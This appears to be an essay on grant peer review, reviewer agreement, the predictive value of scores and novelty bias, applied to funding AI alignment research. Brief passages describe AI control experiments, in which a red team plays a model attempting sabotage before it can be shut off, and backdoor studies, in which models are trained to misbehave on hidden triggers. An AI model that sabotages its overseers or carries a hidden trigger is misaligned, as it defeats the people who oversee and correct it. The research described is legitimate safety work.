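# Peer review, program officers and lotteries in funding AI alignment research

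## How research grants are awarded, and why alignment is a hard case

A research grant is money that a government agency, a charity or a company gives a researcher to carry out a particular project. Together, applicants nearly always ask for more than the funder has, so every funder needs a way to choose. Public agencies mostly use peer review, in which other researchers from the applicant's field judge the proposals. Some agencies also give their own staff considerable discretion, and a few let one reviewer overrule the others. Since the 2010s, several have drawn lots among proposals that reviewers considered good enough.

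AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Governments have only recently begun to fund it through grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £27 million that offers up to £1 million per project and sometimes more. Alignment researchers disagree about which methods work and which results would count as progress. A funder that wants experts to review proposals therefore has to decide which experts to ask.

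### One grant round, from call to award

A grant round begins when a funder publishes a call for proposals. At the US National Science Foundation, which supports most sciences outside medicine, applicants then have at least 90 days to write. NSF staff first check that each proposal is complete and follows the rules, and they may return those that fail this check without review. A program officer, the employee who runs the grant program, sends the rest to outside experts, who write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. The reviewers judge intellectual merit (what the project would add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it would do for society). NSF long required at least three reviews. In December 2025, with fewer staff and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum to two and let a staff member write one when outside reviewers cannot be found.

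According to UKRI's *What happens after you submit your proposal*, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adds a step in which applicants see the reviews and may respond before the panel meets. The panel then ranks the proposals based on the reviews and responses, without reviewing the proposals again, so that applicants aren't marked down for criticisms they had no chance to answer.

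The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, scores grant proposals by panel vote. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the usual procedure. At least three panel members write critiques of each proposal and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel discusses roughly the better-scoring half of the proposals, and then every member votes on a score, including those who wrote no critique. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, NIH's institute for infectious diseases, the votes are averaged, rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten. If twelve members of a twenty-member panel vote 2 and eight vote 3, the average is 2.4 and the score is 24. If one member had voted 4 instead of 2, the score would be 25.

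Proposals are ranked by score, and the budget determines how far down the ranking funding goes. At the British council, a programme manager works out how many proposals on the list the money will cover, and the panel chair agrees the funding line, which UKRI calls the financial cut-off point. This line can be very high. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), from a pseudonymous scientist's blog, puts NIH's success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%, largely because of a change in how NIH pays for multi-year grants.

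In the United States the ranking is only advisory. An NSF program officer weighs the reviews and the balance of the whole portfolio, then recommends awards to a division director, and a proposal rated "excellent" by every reviewer may still be rejected. Some NIH institutes used to publish paylines, score cut-offs that helped applicants judge their chances of funding. *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026), written by thirteen directors and acting directors, explains that NIH no longer allows them. Directors now make the final choice based on scientific merit, mission, program balance, career stage, geography and cost. In August 2026 NIH proposed withholding the final scores even from its own program staff, who would see only whether a proposal was "most competitive", "competitive" or not discussed. One of its reasons was that scores are "estimates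 with imperfect discriminative ability".

The number of applications also limits how many are discussed. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications in a single round, and most panels will discuss only 30–35% of theirs. The middle third will not be discussed but can still be funded.

### The two errors

A funder can make two errors: funding weak work and rejecting strong work. When the number of awards is fixed, these errors come in pairs. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and has money for 13, and exactly 13 would lead to strong research. If the panel picks eight of those, it also funds five weak projects and rejects five strong ones. The funder can later identify the five weak projects from their final reports, but the five strong ones are among 87 rejected proposals, many of which will never be carried out.

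Agencies also keep the evidence to themselves. Buck and Marcum, in a 2025 article that the Good Science Project republished, complain that funders almost never release the proposals they reject. When the US National Academies were evaluating NIH's small-business grants for Congress, NIH refused to share the review scores. Researchers can volunteer their own proposals to the Open Grants database, but it holds only 290, of which 65 are listed as unfunded. NIH receives over 50,000 research project applications a year. The volunteered proposals are also a skewed sample, since people who resubmit the same weak idea every year have little reason to publish it.

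The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* describes Douglas Prasher, who cloned the gene for a fluorescent protein that became essential to Nobel-winning work. Prasher could not get NIH funding and ended up driving a courtesy car for a dealership. Katalin Karikó, whose early work on mRNA contributed to several Covid vaccines, was demoted at the University of Pennsylvania because she could not get NIH grants. We know about these researchers because the science succeeded anyway. Their cases prove that funders sometimes reject important work, but we can't use them to estimate how often, and they exclude ideas that were abandoned after rejection.

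Some strong proposals are rejected even when reviewers judge them correctly, because there are more strong proposals than grants. DrugMonkey, who served on an NIH panel whose proposals were up for funding in fiscal 2026, remembers many more proposals with top scores than the few that won awards.

A funder may see when a project it funded fails, but not when a project it rejected would have succeeded. Such a funder will probably work harder to avoid funding failures, and so favour proposals that look safe.

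### What "peer" review takes for granted

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within a paradigm, a body of theory and model solutions from which students learn what a good question looks like and when it has been answered. A field is pre-paradigmatic while its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. During this period, rival schools each build from their own foundations and choose their own experiments. One of Kuhn's examples was electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena, others thought repulsion was just as basic, and a third group pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's work eventually gave the field a shared paradigm.

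Peer review is easiest once a field has agreed on its main problems and methods. A specialist in computational complexity who reads a plan to prove a new lower bound (a proof that any method of solving a problem needs at least a certain number of steps) knows what kind of result this is, how earlier attempts have gone and what would follow from it. NIH asks its reviewers about the importance of the research, its rigor and feasibility, and the applicants' expertise and resources. Importance is hard to judge without an accepted list of open problems, and rigor is hard to judge without accepted methods. Even judging expertise requires some agreement among colleagues about what counts as a track record. NIH also lets reviewers decide how to weigh these factors, which does little harm when their instincts agree.

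In established fields, funders are confident that expert reviewers can judge the merit of proposals. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policy, called competition with expert review the best method of awarding funds, and 96% of NSF staff in its survey found it clear how to assess intellectual merit. But reviewers who all find a criterion clear can still give the same proposal very different marks, and they often do.

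The philosopher Donald Gillies doubts that expertise helps much even there. In *Selecting applications for funding*, Gillies (2014) imagines four research programmes attacking the same problem, with the third proving right decades later. Gillies argues that nobody could have known this at the start, but that most researchers believe in their own approach, which puts small schools at a disadvantage. If 60% of a field follows one approach and 5% another, and a proposal needs two randomly chosen referees who both share its approach, the large school's proposals pass 36% of the time and the small school's 0.25% of the time. A twelvefold difference in numbers becomes a 144-fold difference in the chance of a grant. Real referees are less partisan than that, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures.

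Gillies's historical case is Harald zur Hausen, who held that a papilloma virus causes cervical cancer when nearly everyone else suspected a herpes virus. In 1972, the audience at a Florida conference titled "Herpesvirus and Cervical Cancer" reportedly heard his criticisms in stony silence. A German university funded his work, and he won the Nobel Prize in 2008. The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gillies describes no grant panel turning zur Hausen down and only infers that one would have, and because most minority programmes presumably fail for good reasons. Virologists also had a great advantage over researchers in a field without a paradigm, because they agreed on the kind of evidence that could settle the matter, such as the genetic material of the virus in tumour cells.

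### Rival ideas of progress in alignment

Alignment researchers often lack an agreed test of that sort. Control researchers, for instance, assume that an AI model may be trying to sabotage its developers, and study whether the developers could still get useful work out of it. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, described the standard experiment in a call for proposals in early 2025. A "blue team" builds a system of checks around a model that performs valuable tasks. A "red team" then plays the part of the untrustworthy model and designs an attack policy, a way to achieve some harmful side goal before the blue team can shut the model off. Researchers can measure progress by whether they get more useful work with less undetected sabotage.

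The "heuristic arguments" agenda of Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, seeks formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, which might then predict the rare inputs that would make it behave badly. Progress on this agenda is mathematical. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about 2023, dismisses the approach as "galaxy-brained math proofs", arguing that nearly all advances in deep learning have come from experiment, hacks and intuition, and that advances in alignment probably will too. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, computer scientists who advise the Alignment Project, take nearly the opposite view. They regard provable guarantees as fundamental because AI systems attract adversaries, and a solution has to survive something actively searching for its weak points.

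A third group thinks it is too early for either. Researchers in agent foundations study what it means for a system to be an agent or to have a goal. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an undated note from the agent foundations group Dovetail, explains that many of its research problems amount to finding definitions or clearing up confusion.

Suppose a researcher proposes to define mathematically when a physical system counts as having a goal. A reviewer from agent foundations might see this as the first step towards everything else. A control researcher might see no experiment, no baseline and no way to tell in three years whether the project had worked. The agent foundations reviewer, in turn, might judge a control evaluation on current models to be competent engineering with little bearing on systems far more capable than their overseers. Both reviewers would be carefully applying the standards of a real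 school of research, and their average score would depend mainly on who was on the panel.

### How much of the field the label fits

Many alignment researchers would object that this picture is out of date, or true only of theorists. Much of the alignment work of 2025 and 2026 is ordinary empirical machine learning. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its call for proposals, which covered 21 research areas, most of them experimental, and it described what a good project would look like in each. A study of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) had to show the model competently pursuing a forbidden goal, not just blundering or hallucinating. Open Philanthropy held purely conceptual work on AI risk to a higher standard than most other topics.

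Some of these areas already resemble what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles whose solutions their colleagues can recognise. In work on backdoors, for example, one team trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, and others test whether safety training removes the behaviour. Early backdoors survived safety training, later methods detected or removed some of them, and other teams have studied triggers based on a text's meaning instead of its exact wording. Any competent machine-learning researcher can follow this work and judge how well the defences are doing, so a panel of such researchers is fully qualified to review proposals of this kind as peers.

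However, the same call ended with a request for "moonshots", because Open Philanthropy thought it possible that no approach then under discussion would be enough to align a superintelligent system. The UK AI Security Institute also considers today's methods of training and controlling AI probably insufficient for future systems, and seeks help from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the Alignment Project, says that much research is still needed just to make the goals of alignment concrete. These views raise doubts about the relevance of the backdoor experiments, not about how well they were done. Researchers plant a backdoor as a stand-in for misbehaviour that might arise by itself, and no result about the planted backdoor can establish how well it represents such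 misbehaviour.

Dovetail's note holds that people in AI safety broadly agree on the problems but lack shared concepts and methods for attacking them. Empirical researchers have the methods, but they disagree among themselves and with the theorists about how much the results matter. Both descriptions can be right about their own part of the field. The term "pre-paradigmatic" fits the theoretical agendas well and work within the empirical ones badly, and it fits the choice between agendas best of all. A panel could probably rank ten backdoor proposals, but it has much less authority to rank the best of them against a new definition of agency, because the experts lack a common standard for comparing the two. A public program for alignment research will receive both kinds of proposal in the same round, with one budget to cover them. The panel could make the comparison anyway, or leave it to a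 program officer, a single reviewer with the right to overrule the rest, or a lottery.

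## How far reviewers agree, and what their scores predict

When a panel meets, nobody can check its scores against the true quality of the proposals. Researchers who study peer review therefore ask whether other reviewers would have given the same scores (inter-rater reliability) and whether the projects with better scores went on to produce better research (predictive validity). Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, but if scores depend mostly on who happened to review the proposals, they can't predict much.

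### When more reviewers help

In the simplest model, a reviewer's score is the quality of the proposal plus an error. If v is the variance of quality across all the proposals and s² is the variance of the errors, the reliability of a single reviewer is

r = v / (v + s²)

With r = 0.2, a fifth of the variation in scores comes from the proposals and the rest from error. Averaging several reviewers helps because independent errors partly cancel. The average of k reviewers has an error variance of s²/k, while v stays the same. Putting s²/k in place of s² and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

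R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.2, the reliability R is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, for three reviewers and 2/2.8, or 0.71, for ten. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good reliability, which would take twelve such reviewers.

All this assumes that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of c. The error variance of their average is then

s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

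Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With s² = 1 and c = 0.4, the error variance is 0.60 for three reviewers and 0.46 for ten, and it stays above 0.40 however large the panel is. The table shows the effect on scores when v = 0.25, the value at which a single reviewer's r is 0.2 if errors are independent.

| Reviewers | Error variance, independent errors | Share of score variation due to quality | Error variance, errors correlated at 0.4 | Share of score variation due to quality |
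|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 43% | 0.60 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 71% | 0.46 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 96% | 0.41 | 38% |

A funder can't detect shared errors by measuring agreement, because reviewers who make the same mistake give similar scores, which raises agreement. In the example with shared errors, any two reviewers' scores would have a correlation of 0.52, and the Spearman-Brown formula would give a panel of ten an excellent reliability of 0.92. But only 35% of the variation in that panel's average scores would reflect quality.

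Reviewers from the same school of research are likely to make the same mistakes, because they learned what a good project looks like from the same papers. If ten AI control researchers wrongly mark down a proposal to define goals mathematically, adding an eleventh won't correct the error.

Including reviewers from more than one school of thought might make a panel's average score more accurate. Suppose that reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a school and none between schools. The average score of four reviewers, two from each of two schools, then has 0.35 times the error variance of a single reviewer's score, compared with 0.46 times for ten reviewers from one school. The four would also disagree more, so a funder that judged panels by their agreement would prefer the less accurate panel. This calculation assumes that both schools are trying to estimate the same thing. If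 they want different things from research, averaging their scores is closer to holding a vote, and the result depends on how many reviewers each school has on the panel.

### Agreement between individual reviewers

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Each proposal typically received three to five reviews, and their average had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed eight to 14 reviewers per proposal.

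American estimates vary more. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, 2019) analysed scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of the same 48 NIH proposals. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers combined, and calculated that reaching even 0.5 would take twelve. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (*When zero may not be zero*, 2021) used 2,076 NIH applications and estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three.

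Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of proposals. All 48 in the first study eventually won funding, some after revision, whereas Erosheva and colleagues sampled from the full range of applications. A narrower range of quality reduces v but not s², so reliability falls even if reviewers are just as careful. When Erosheva and colleagues left out the weakest third of their applications, estimated reliability among the rest dropped to zero. The same effect helps explain the best-known result in this literature. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied 25 applications, all of which eventually won NIH funding, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

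Erosheva and colleagues object to reading such zeros as proof that peer review is arbitrary. NIH asks reviewers to place each proposal among all possible submissions, and across that range reviewers agree fairly well. This is a good defence of using peer review to screen out weak proposals, but it is less help to a funder with a success rate of 13%, whose hardest choices all fall within the range where agreement disappears. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal cleared a hypothetical funding threshold in 81–82% of cases for poor proposals but only 33–35% for top-scoring ones. Some of that difference is due to chance, because few scores clear a high threshold and two reviewers will therefore often both reject a proposal.

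*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* is an apparent exception, describing very high agreement among the experts who review these European research grants, both before and after they discuss a proposal. However, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell proposals apart. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores, but its single-review reliability was the lowest because its reviewers gave most proposals similar marks.

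Choosing reviewers with more expertise doesn't seem to make them agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, contrary to their prediction. This may be because specialists know more about the questions on which informed people differ.

Harsh and lenient marking isn't the main cause of disagreement either. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one of the researchers behind the 25-application study says that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score. In the much larger Norwegian data, however, stable habits of this kind explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and removing them would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement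 came from how particular reviewers judged particular proposals, which is also where a difference between schools would show up.

Forscher and colleagues found that, of the scoring criteria, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. They agreed much less about significance, for which a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers probably agree more about the investigator because they can all count an applicant's papers and grants and get roughly the same number. Forscher and colleagues point out that this makes the judgement reliable without making it valid. In alignment, the schools of thought disagree about significance, so a panel that comes to favour the criteria it can agree on will probably end up scoring applicants on their CVs.

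### What discussion does

Panels meet partly to resolve differences between reviewers. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues tested whether this works in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017). They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them into four panels and gave the panels applications from the same pool of 25. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Average alpha within a panel rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores. Between panels it fell from 0.23 to −0.05, so the panels ended up agreeing no better than chance.

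One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three of the panels (lower is better), and the fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. Pier and colleagues filmed the meetings, and the recordings show that such gaps arise because each panel works out for itself what the numbers mean. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers had settled on a 4 for a proposal when the chair remarked that four was "a very high score" given the concerns they had heard. All three switched to 5, and the proposal finished with a 50, while another panel gave it a 30.

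This experiment was small. Only twelve applications were discussed by two or more panels, and all 25 applications came from the narrow range of proposals that eventually won funding. An earlier Finnish study gives it some support. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 health research proposals. As Wang (2026) recounts in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Discussion may still be worthwhile, since a member can catch a factual mistake or explain an unfamiliar method. But a funder that runs only one panel sees its members converge and does not learn what another panel would have decided.

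### How many decisions would change

It is hard to tell from a reliability coefficient how many awards would change with different reviewers. Cole, Cole and Simon measured this directly in 1981 by sending 150 NSF proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics to new reviewers. NSF had funded half of the proposals and rejected half. With the new reviews, about a quarter of the decisions would have changed. Coin flips would have changed half, so NSF's decisions were about midway between perfect consistency and chance. Agreement was no higher in physics than in the social sciences. This counts against expecting reviewers in a mature field to agree about new proposals, although Hesselberg and colleagues found somewhat less disagreement in mathematics and the natural sciences than in the humanities.

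Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared how a committee of eleven and pairs of individual reviewers assessed the same 32 proposals at a Canadian hospital research institute. According to Wang, even the proposal ranked first had a 9% to 35% chance of falling below the funding line, because some pairs of reviewers would have scored it too low.

The most cited figures come from *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011), which used the scores that Australia's medical research council had relied on to judge 2,705 proposals in 2009. Each panel had seven to 13 members. To simulate a slightly different panel of nine, for example, the researchers drew nine scores at random from the original nine, with repeats allowed, so some members could count more than once and others not at all. They repeated this many times and compared the proposals' ranks with the funding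 line.

Only 255 proposals, or 9% of the total, stayed above the line in every draw, and 1,662 never reached it. The other 788 were above it in some draws and below it in others. The council had rejected 423 of these and funded 365, or 59% of the 620 proposals it funded in total.

The 59% includes proposals that missed the funding line in only a few draws, so it is easy to read too much into it. But the method understates the role of chance in one respect. Panel members scored each proposal after hearing the same two spokespeople introduce it, so their scores weren't independent. Redrawing scores within a panel also can't reproduce the differences between panels seen in the filmed NIH-style meetings. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their simulated ones.

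Larger panels reduced the number of uncertain cases. Graves and colleagues put the cost at about A$18,500, or 3% of an average grant, for each additional proposal that fell clearly above or below the funding line. That is small compared with the cost of applying, since applicants bore 85% of the round's total cost and spent a median of 22 working days on each proposal. But in a field with rival schools of thought, the extra money would buy much less if the added reviewers came from the school that already dominated the panel.

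### Whether better scores lead to better research

The strongest evidence that reviewers' scores predict a grant's results comes from a 2015 study by Li and Agha, which appears in full in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. They counted the publications and citations produced by 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Panels might simply reward famous applicants, who would have been cited anyway, so Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and institution. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) still went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

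Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, since NIH rarely funds anything outside that range today. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more productive half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

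Both results can be true because even a small average difference is easy to detect across 137,215 grants, although individual grants vary widely. The median was 116 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A large agency that makes thousands of awards may gain a good deal from a 15% edge. In a new program that makes twenty awards, one or two grants that happened to be highly cited would hide the difference.

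Smaller studies mostly point the same way as the reanalysis. Wang summarises two from NIH's heart and lung institute. Lauer and colleagues (2015) checked whether scores could separate the grants that led to a highly cited paper from those that did not, using 6,873 grants from thirty years. They obtained an area under the curve of 0.52. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is a coin toss. Danthi and colleagues (2015) made use of an accident of policy. In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus gave the institute extra money, with which it funded 165 grants that had missed the line. These had smaller budgets and less time than the 458 grants that had met the line, but Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars. (The study was too imprecise to prove that the two groups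 were equally good.)

A few results are more favourable. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues at the American Institute of Biological Sciences found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 funded projects (*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, 2014). But *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* reports correlations close to zero for Hungary's Momentum grants. Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of grant peer review and concluded that it is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

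### Why funded grants are a poor test

Almost all of this evidence has the same weakness: funders can observe the results only of grants they made. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate the problem with an old test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike devised to predict who would complete pilot training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success among all candidates, but only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. The correlation fell because these candidates all had high scores, and the differences between their scores were small compared with everything else that affects a trainee. A school that had admitted only this 13% might have wrongly concluded that its test was nearly useless.

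Researchers can compare NIH scores with results only for projects that were funded. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17% of them, and 97% of those funded had scores in the best 30%. NIH staff chose the few exceptions for other reasons, so they don't represent poorly scored applications in general. Li and Agha found that grants with scores in the worst half, about 1% of their sample, earned more citations than their scores implied. Staff also negotiate changes to a project before funding it, especially when its score is poor, so reviewers scored a different plan from the one carried out.

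A standard correction for restricted range assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the relationship with later results is equally steep everywhere. If scores explain 1% of the variation in results among the best fifth of proposals, their correlation with results in that group is about 0.1. The correction raises it to roughly 0.2 for all proposals, which would still be weak. The assumptions are doubtful, though, and panels may be much better at spotting hopeless proposals than this correlation implies. Testing that directly would require funding hopeless proposals, which few people would want to do. Studying conference papers avoids this problem because they can be cited even after rejection, and Wang found that papers with higher average scores were later cited more.

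The restricted-range figures are the relevant ones for a funder deciding how to choose near its funding line, because the proposals there are all good. The full-range figures matter when someone proposes abolishing review and drawing lots among all applications, which the evidence does not support.

### When citations are the wrong yardstick

Most of these studies treat citations as a measure of good research. Lindner and Nakamura think this is a mistake even in medicine. Scientists choose references largely to support an argument, and some papers with over 1,000 citations have turned out to be invalid or impossible to reproduce.

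Citations are also harder to use as a check on review scores in a young field, because the people who review proposals are mostly the same people who write the papers that cite the results. A preference they share will raise both scores and citation counts. In Gillies's imaginary field, 60% of researchers follow one approach and 5% another. If researchers cite only their own school, a paper from the large school has twelve times as many potential citers as one from the small school, whichever approach is right. A panel drawn from the large school would then predict citations very well, because its shared error would affect both the scores and the citations.

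A failure to predict citations would be just as hard to interpret. The panel might have chosen badly, or it might have funded work whose value takes a long time to show. Li and Agha counted only papers that appeared within five years of an award. The herpes researchers would probably have scored higher than zur Hausen on a five-year count that began in 1972. A public program for alignment research could do better in empirical areas by checking whether other teams can reproduce a result or use a method. Nobody has an equivalent test for a new definition of agency, so the program might not know for decades whether its reviewers were right about one.

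### What the line does to careers

If nearly equal proposals fall on different sides of the funding cutoff, some researchers get money and others don't for reasons that have little to do with their work. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* suggests that this luck doesn't even out over a career. The study combined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs at six funders in four countries. At every funder, researchers who won a grant early were more likely to win again later. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more.

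RoRI found that the gap arose mainly because researchers who had already won funding applied more often. Reviewers' being impressed by an earlier grant mattered less, even though track record is the criterion they agree on most. Fairer reviewing in later rounds would therefore do little to close the gap, since a panel can only fund proposals it receives. A small school of research seems particularly vulnerable. If it has only a handful of junior members and two of them stop applying after narrow rejections, the next panel will see fewer of its ideas, and a later one will have fewer of its members to call on as reviewers.

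RoRI concluded that there was little robust evidence that early failure makes researchers stronger. It compared near misses, who had only just failed to win a grant, with near hits, who had only just won one. Among those who applied again, the near misses had a higher citation impact. But researchers without a grant are more likely to apply again if their work has gone well in the meantime, so the comparison leaves out many near misses whose work went badly.

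Vincent Traag, who led the study, suggests that funders tell applicants who narrowly missed funding how close they came, encourage them to reapply and perhaps offer them some money in the meantime. Graves and colleagues similarly proposed telling applicants if their proposal stayed below the funding line in every simulated panel, which could save them weeks of work.

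## Whether panels penalise novelty and risk

If reviewers' errors were purely random, they would help unusual proposals as often as they harmed them. Many scientists suspect that reviewers are also biased against unusual work. Adding more reviewers to a panel wouldn't reduce such a bias, because they would share it.

Complaints that panels penalise novelty and risk usually treat the two as one. A proposal is novel to the extent that it departs from existing work, and risky to the extent that its success is uncertain. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) argue in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that the two should be kept separate. Their example of novelty without much risk is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren contradicted decades of medical opinion, but their idea was simple to test. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall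 swallowed some to show that they caused gastritis. The teams that raced to make human insulin in the late 1970s took on more risk but with less novelty. Other scientists had already worked out how to splice genes, but a team could still fail to get the protein to fold properly, or lose to a competitor.

### Reviewers who know the subject

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to work like their own, whereas Gillies's argument about large and small schools assumes that they favour it. The experiment was part of a real competition at an American medical school, which offered twelve prizes of $2,500 for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 submissions. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on the disease, and randomly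 assigned each of them 15 submissions, giving 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. The evaluators worked alone and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how much each proposal's keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators with the least overlap scored proposals about a point higher than those with the most. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in quality can't explain this. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults.

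Danielle Li found the opposite pattern at NIH, where proposals citing panel members were more likely to win a grant. But NIH panels know who the applicants are and discuss them openly, so a member can favour or trust a colleague. The medical school's evaluators could not do this. They also differed more in subject than in school of thought, so the experiment is weak evidence of how control and agent foundations researchers would treat each other's proposals.

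It does imply that scores from different reviewers are hard to compare. If a panel has three specialists in backdoors and none in agent foundations, the backdoor proposals may score lower because someone understood them well enough to object. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 submissions using only the score from the evaluator with the closest expertise, submissions moved an average of 32 places from their original rank, though some of that movement is noise from relying on a single score.

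### The penalty for novelty

The same experiment produced the best-known evidence that reviewers penalise novelty. Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to label each proposal with terms from the standard list used to index medical papers. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in some 21 million published papers. After adjusting for other differences between proposals, they estimated that the most novel would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel.

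This would be a very large effect on a 10-point scale, but it is less secure than the finding about specialists. Boudreau and colleagues randomised which evaluators scored each proposal but not how novel the proposals were, so they had to adjust for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and details such as the number of figures. They had this information only for applicants from the medical school itself, which left 689 pairs and at most 72 proposals. Without any adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, so Boudreau and colleagues doubt that some hidden weakness of novel proposals explains it. Still, the large figure depends on the adjustments being right.

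A little novelty raised a proposal's score with the evaluators, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

The working paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012), *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, describes a uniform penalty of 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places out of 150. This sounds both milder and more sweeping than the published result, but part of the contrast comes from the units. The published figure covers the whole range from least to most novel, and one standard deviation on that scale corresponds to a penalty of about 0.8 points. The working paper also reports that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty, which would mean that evaluators were reacting to something besides risk.

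Counting new keyword pairs works well as a measure of novelty in medicine, where a novel project often applies a known technique to a disease for the first time. It would work badly for theoretical alignment research, because a new mathematical definition of a goal might use only familiar terms and still differ from everything else in the field.

### How criticism spreads

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether reviewers give more weight to criticism than to praise. They recruited 369 evaluators for 97 proposals in two medical research competitions. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a made-up range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only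 0.45.

The study's design accounts for some of this difference. Evaluators who had given very high scores were never shown higher ones, so the two groups started from different scores. Among the 430 cases where the original score was in the middle and the evaluator could have been shown either higher or lower scores, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, which is hardly a difference. The gap reappears, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compare the same evaluator's reactions to different proposals.

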